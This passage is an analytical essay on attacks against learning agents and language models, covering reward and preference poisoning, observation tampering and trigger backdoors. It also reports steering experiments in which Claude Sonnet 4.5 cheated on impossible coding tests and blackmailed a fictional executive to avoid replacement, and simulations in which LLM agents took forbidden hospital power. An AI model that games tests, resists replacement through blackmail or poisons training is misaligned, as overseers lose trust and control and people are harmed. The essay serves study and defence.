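In a reward-poisoning attack, someone alters the rewards an agent learns from. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a paper on wireless networks, describes an attacker who waits until the agent is doing well and then reverses the sign of its reward or multiplies it by a number below 1. The agent learns that its best actions are harmful. The paper makes the strong assumption that the attacker knows both the environment and the learning algorithm.

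Suppose an attacker reverses the delivery robot's reward whenever its estimate for a route is above 9. The robot takes the short route and receives −10 instead of 10. With a learning rate of 0.2, its estimate drops from 10 to 6. The robot now prefers the long route, which it values at 8, and won't go back to check the short one, so the attacker can stop after one false reward. Halving the reward would have lowered the estimate only to 9, and the robot would have kept using the short route. A single false entry on a danger list could also make an agent avoid something permanently.

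An attacker who wants the robot to ignore a real danger has a harder job. The robot keeps returning to the danger and getting hurt, so the attacker has to hide every accident.

Attackers can also choose when to corrupt the reward. *When Critics Disagree* (2026) targets soft actor-critic, a learning method that trains two Q-networks, or critics. A step becomes eligible for attack when the critics disagree about the current action, and the attacker then subtracts a small, bounded amount from the reward with a set probability. If 20% of steps are eligible and the probability is 0.25, the attacker alters only 5% of rewards, at times when the agent is least certain. Ju and colleagues had their robot make smaller safety corrections when its critics disagreed, but an attacker who can see the critics could use their disagreement to time an attack.

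*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, cites attacks that cut agents' Atari scores to nearly random levels by delaying or withholding rewards. Another attack got agents to take the attacker's chosen action in 75% of the targeted states. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a proof that an adaptive attacker can install a harmful policy in agents that use a table of values, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of states.

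Not every task is this vulnerable. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly when an attacker with a limited budget can force a chosen policy in linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. Some tasks resist small-budget attacks even if the agent uses an ordinary learning algorithm. For example, in a one-step task, an attacker who can change any reward by at most 0.9 can make the robot's short route look worth no less than 9.1 and the long route no more than 8.9, so the robot still takes the short one. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also applied their theory to linear approximations of deep reinforcement learning tasks and report that it distinguished the vulnerable ones.

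Freezing the network's weights after training doesn't always protect the agent, because some agents adapt by reading a record of their recent actions and rewards. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies attackers who alter that record while the agent is in use. Attackers also don't always need access to a numerical reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training signal comes from people's choices between pairs of outputs, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) presents attacks on those choices.

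A separate limit on cost protects the robot from inflated rewards, but only as far as the cost measurement is secure. With an average heat budget of 1 per trip, the robot takes the short route on a quarter of its trips, however much an attacker inflates the reward. If an attacker instead halves the heat readings, the route appears to cost 2 instead of 4, so the robot takes it on half of its trips and its true average cost rises to 2.

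### Altered observations

An attacker can also change what a trained agent sees without tampering with its training. A poster of flames could make a cool corridor look dangerous. A filter over the camera could hide the glow of a furnace, which would lower the predicted cost when it should be high.

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who can't look inside the controller. The attacker trains three models on recorded demonstrations. One imitates the controller's choices, one predicts the next observation, and one scores how likely that observation is to violate a safety constraint. The attacker then looks for a small change to the current observation that would make the imitated controller choose an action whose predicted result is dangerous. The change doesn't affect the robot's real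 surroundings, so it can cause harm only through the action the controller takes in response.

The paper also warns that total cost can hide the damage an attack does. Suppose a robot normally runs for 1,000 steps and breaks a safety rule on 5% of them, for a total cost of 50. Under attack, it breaks the rule on 15% of steps but falls over after 200, for a total cost of 30. Its total cost is lower, so the attack appears to have made it safer. Evaluators therefore also need the violation rate and the episode length.

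An attacker plants a backdoor by interfering with training so that the agent behaves normally until a trigger appears in its observations. *PNAct* (2025) builds a backdoor into agents that have a separate safety cost, using examples of actions to take and actions to avoid when the trigger is present. Ordinary safety tests are likely to miss the backdoor because they don't include the trigger.

### Emotion vectors in a language model

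Large language models have internal activity that corresponds to emotions, and changing it changes what they do, even though they have no heat sensor or fear model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied this activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. This gave them one vector per emotion, which they could add to or subtract from the model's activity as it worked.

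One test used coding problems that had no honest solution, such as adding up a list faster than the programming language allows. The model could admit this or cheat, for example by writing code that worked only for the lists in the test. Another test put the model in charge of a fictional company's email. The emails showed that the model was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. The table shows how often the model cheated on the list problem and how often it blackmailed the executive. The researchers changed the vectors by 5% of the typical strength of the model's activity.

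| Vector | Behaviour | Subtracted | Unchanged | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate | cheating | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Calm | cheating | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Desperate | blackmail | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Calm | blackmail | 66% | 22% | 0% |

Across seven impossible coding problems, cheating rose from about 5% with the desperate vector strongly subtracted to about 70% with it strongly added. Glover attributes this fourteenfold increase to amplifying desperation, but the figure compares the two extremes rather than the amplified model with the ordinary one. With the calm vector, cheating fell from about 65% to 10% over the same range.

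Adding and subtracting the same vector had opposite effects, so general disruption is a poor explanation for these results. Adding either the happy or the sad vector made blackmail less common, so the effects also can't be explained only by whether a feeling is good or bad. The nervous vector was the closest to an internal warning. Subtracting it increased blackmail and led the model to express fewer moral reservations.

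The blackmail rate has a flaw much like the one in total safety cost. The model often emailed the whole company about the affair when the calm vector was strongly subtracted. Those emails don't count as blackmail, so the rate understates how badly the model behaved.

The vectors also changed the model's stated preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the kind used to rate chess players. Adding the blissful vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and the hostile vector lowered it by 303. The model's weights didn't change, so the vectors changed its choices without affecting how fast it learned.

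Even so, none of these vectors was trained as a cost. They seem to come largely from learning to predict human writing, and they respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters as well as those of the model's own role. They also track the current passage rather than a lasting state. An outsider would need access to the model's internal activity to change them directly, which is possible with openly released models but not through an ordinary chat window.

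### Emotions that arrive through the prompt

Anyone who can write to a model can try to change its mood with words, but the effects are less reliable. In the card-game experiments by Ho and colleagues, anger had no consistent effect across models. The clearest effect was in a simple agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, which settled on one deck (began a run of three identical choices) about 11 rounds earlier when angry. The same design built on GPT-oss-20b settled later when angry. An agent that settles early may miss a better deck, but these changes didn't reliably lead to worse choices in the next stage of the game.

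A model's reported feelings may also have little to do with its choices. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models how they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12. When the models rated each outcome separately, most rated gains as more intense than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale but equal losses only about halfway to the bottom. When two of the models rated all the outcomes together, their ratings became nearly proportional to the amounts of money.

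When the models chose between gambles and sure amounts, they mostly didn't show this preference for gains, and their ratings didn't reliably predict their choices better than the amounts of money did. A designer who used such ratings as a cost signal would therefore get costs that depended on how the question was asked. Taken at face value, Gemini's separate ratings would make an even bet of £10 look attractive. Marks and Vollberg varied only the prompts, so their results don't conflict with the steering experiments, which changed the model's activity directly.

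### Simulated guilt

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) came closer to a working cost signal. Four copies of a language model had to survive 13 turns, and each copy used one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery or take power from a forbidden grid that supplied hospitals and homes. Even in the hardest version, all four could survive by sharing the battery equally.

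The program kept a number called cortisol, which rose when an agent used the forbidden grid. When cortisol passed a threshold, the program added a sentence to the agent's prompt about feeling guilt and wanting to put things right. Another number, called endorphin, rose after cooperation. In the hardest version, use of the grid fell from 69% to 15% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 60% to 13% for Qwen 2.5 72B, adjusted for how long the agents survived.

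Much of this may come from the words rather than the simulated hormones. Mohammadi and Yavari also tried putting the moral and emotional instructions in the prompt from the start. The table gives the average number of violations per game.

| Power available | Model | Instructions only | Hormones | Hormones and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Gemini | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Low | Qwen | 20.8 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
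| Medium | Gemini | 7.3 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| Medium | Qwen | 5.7 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| High | Gemini | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| High | Qwen | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

The instructions were clearly far less effective than the hormones in only one of the six cases, although Mohammadi and Yavari describe them that way overall. When power was plentiful, the instructions did better on average. The result for memory is stronger. Recording each violation and the guilt that followed reduced violations further in every case.

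The guilt also comes too late to prevent a first offence. When they had little power and a memory, Qwen's four agents committed 3.9 violations per game, or about one each. Because the signal reaches the model as text, anyone who can edit the prompt can remove the guilt or add it where it doesn't belong. The models responded to a description of guilt using what they had already learned from human writing, without being trained to treat cortisol as a cost.

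### Defences that work against each other

A defence against one of these failures can make another worse.

| Defence | What it can correct | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test avoided places again | False alarms, including ones an attacker planted | A test is dangerous if someone has hidden a real hazard |
| Assume danger where data are missing | Harm the agent has never felt | It creates false alarms |
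| Compare independent sensors | Tampering with one sensor | Old false labels, and an attacker who reaches every sensor |
| Limit the measured cost | Inflated rewards | Cost readings that are too low |
| Watch a model's emotion vectors | Pressure that doesn't show in its words | Bad behaviour without a strong emotion |

An engineer should check the delivery robot's thermometer against a second one before sending the robot back into a corridor that its fear model predicts is dangerous. If someone has packed the thermometer in ice, repeated tests would teach the robot that a hot corridor is safe. The engineer should also keep a small set of situations whose true danger people have checked, store it where neither the robot nor its training program can change it, and regularly compare the fear model's predictions with it. This would catch many false alarms without any risky trips, but it would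 miss a backdoor unless the set included the trigger.

For language models, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that developers could monitor vectors such as desperation and respond to strong activity with closer checks or human review. This could catch cheating that a reader would miss, since the model sometimes cheated while writing calmly when the researchers added desperation. But the desperate vector also activates when a user writes about being evicted, so a simple alarm would often give false positives. It could also miss the blackmail that followed when the researchers reduced nervousness.

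Adding the calm vector reduced cheating and blackmail but made the model more likely to agree with users who were wrong. Penalising signs of distress during training could be worse, because the model might learn to hide them while the internal activity still affected its behaviour.
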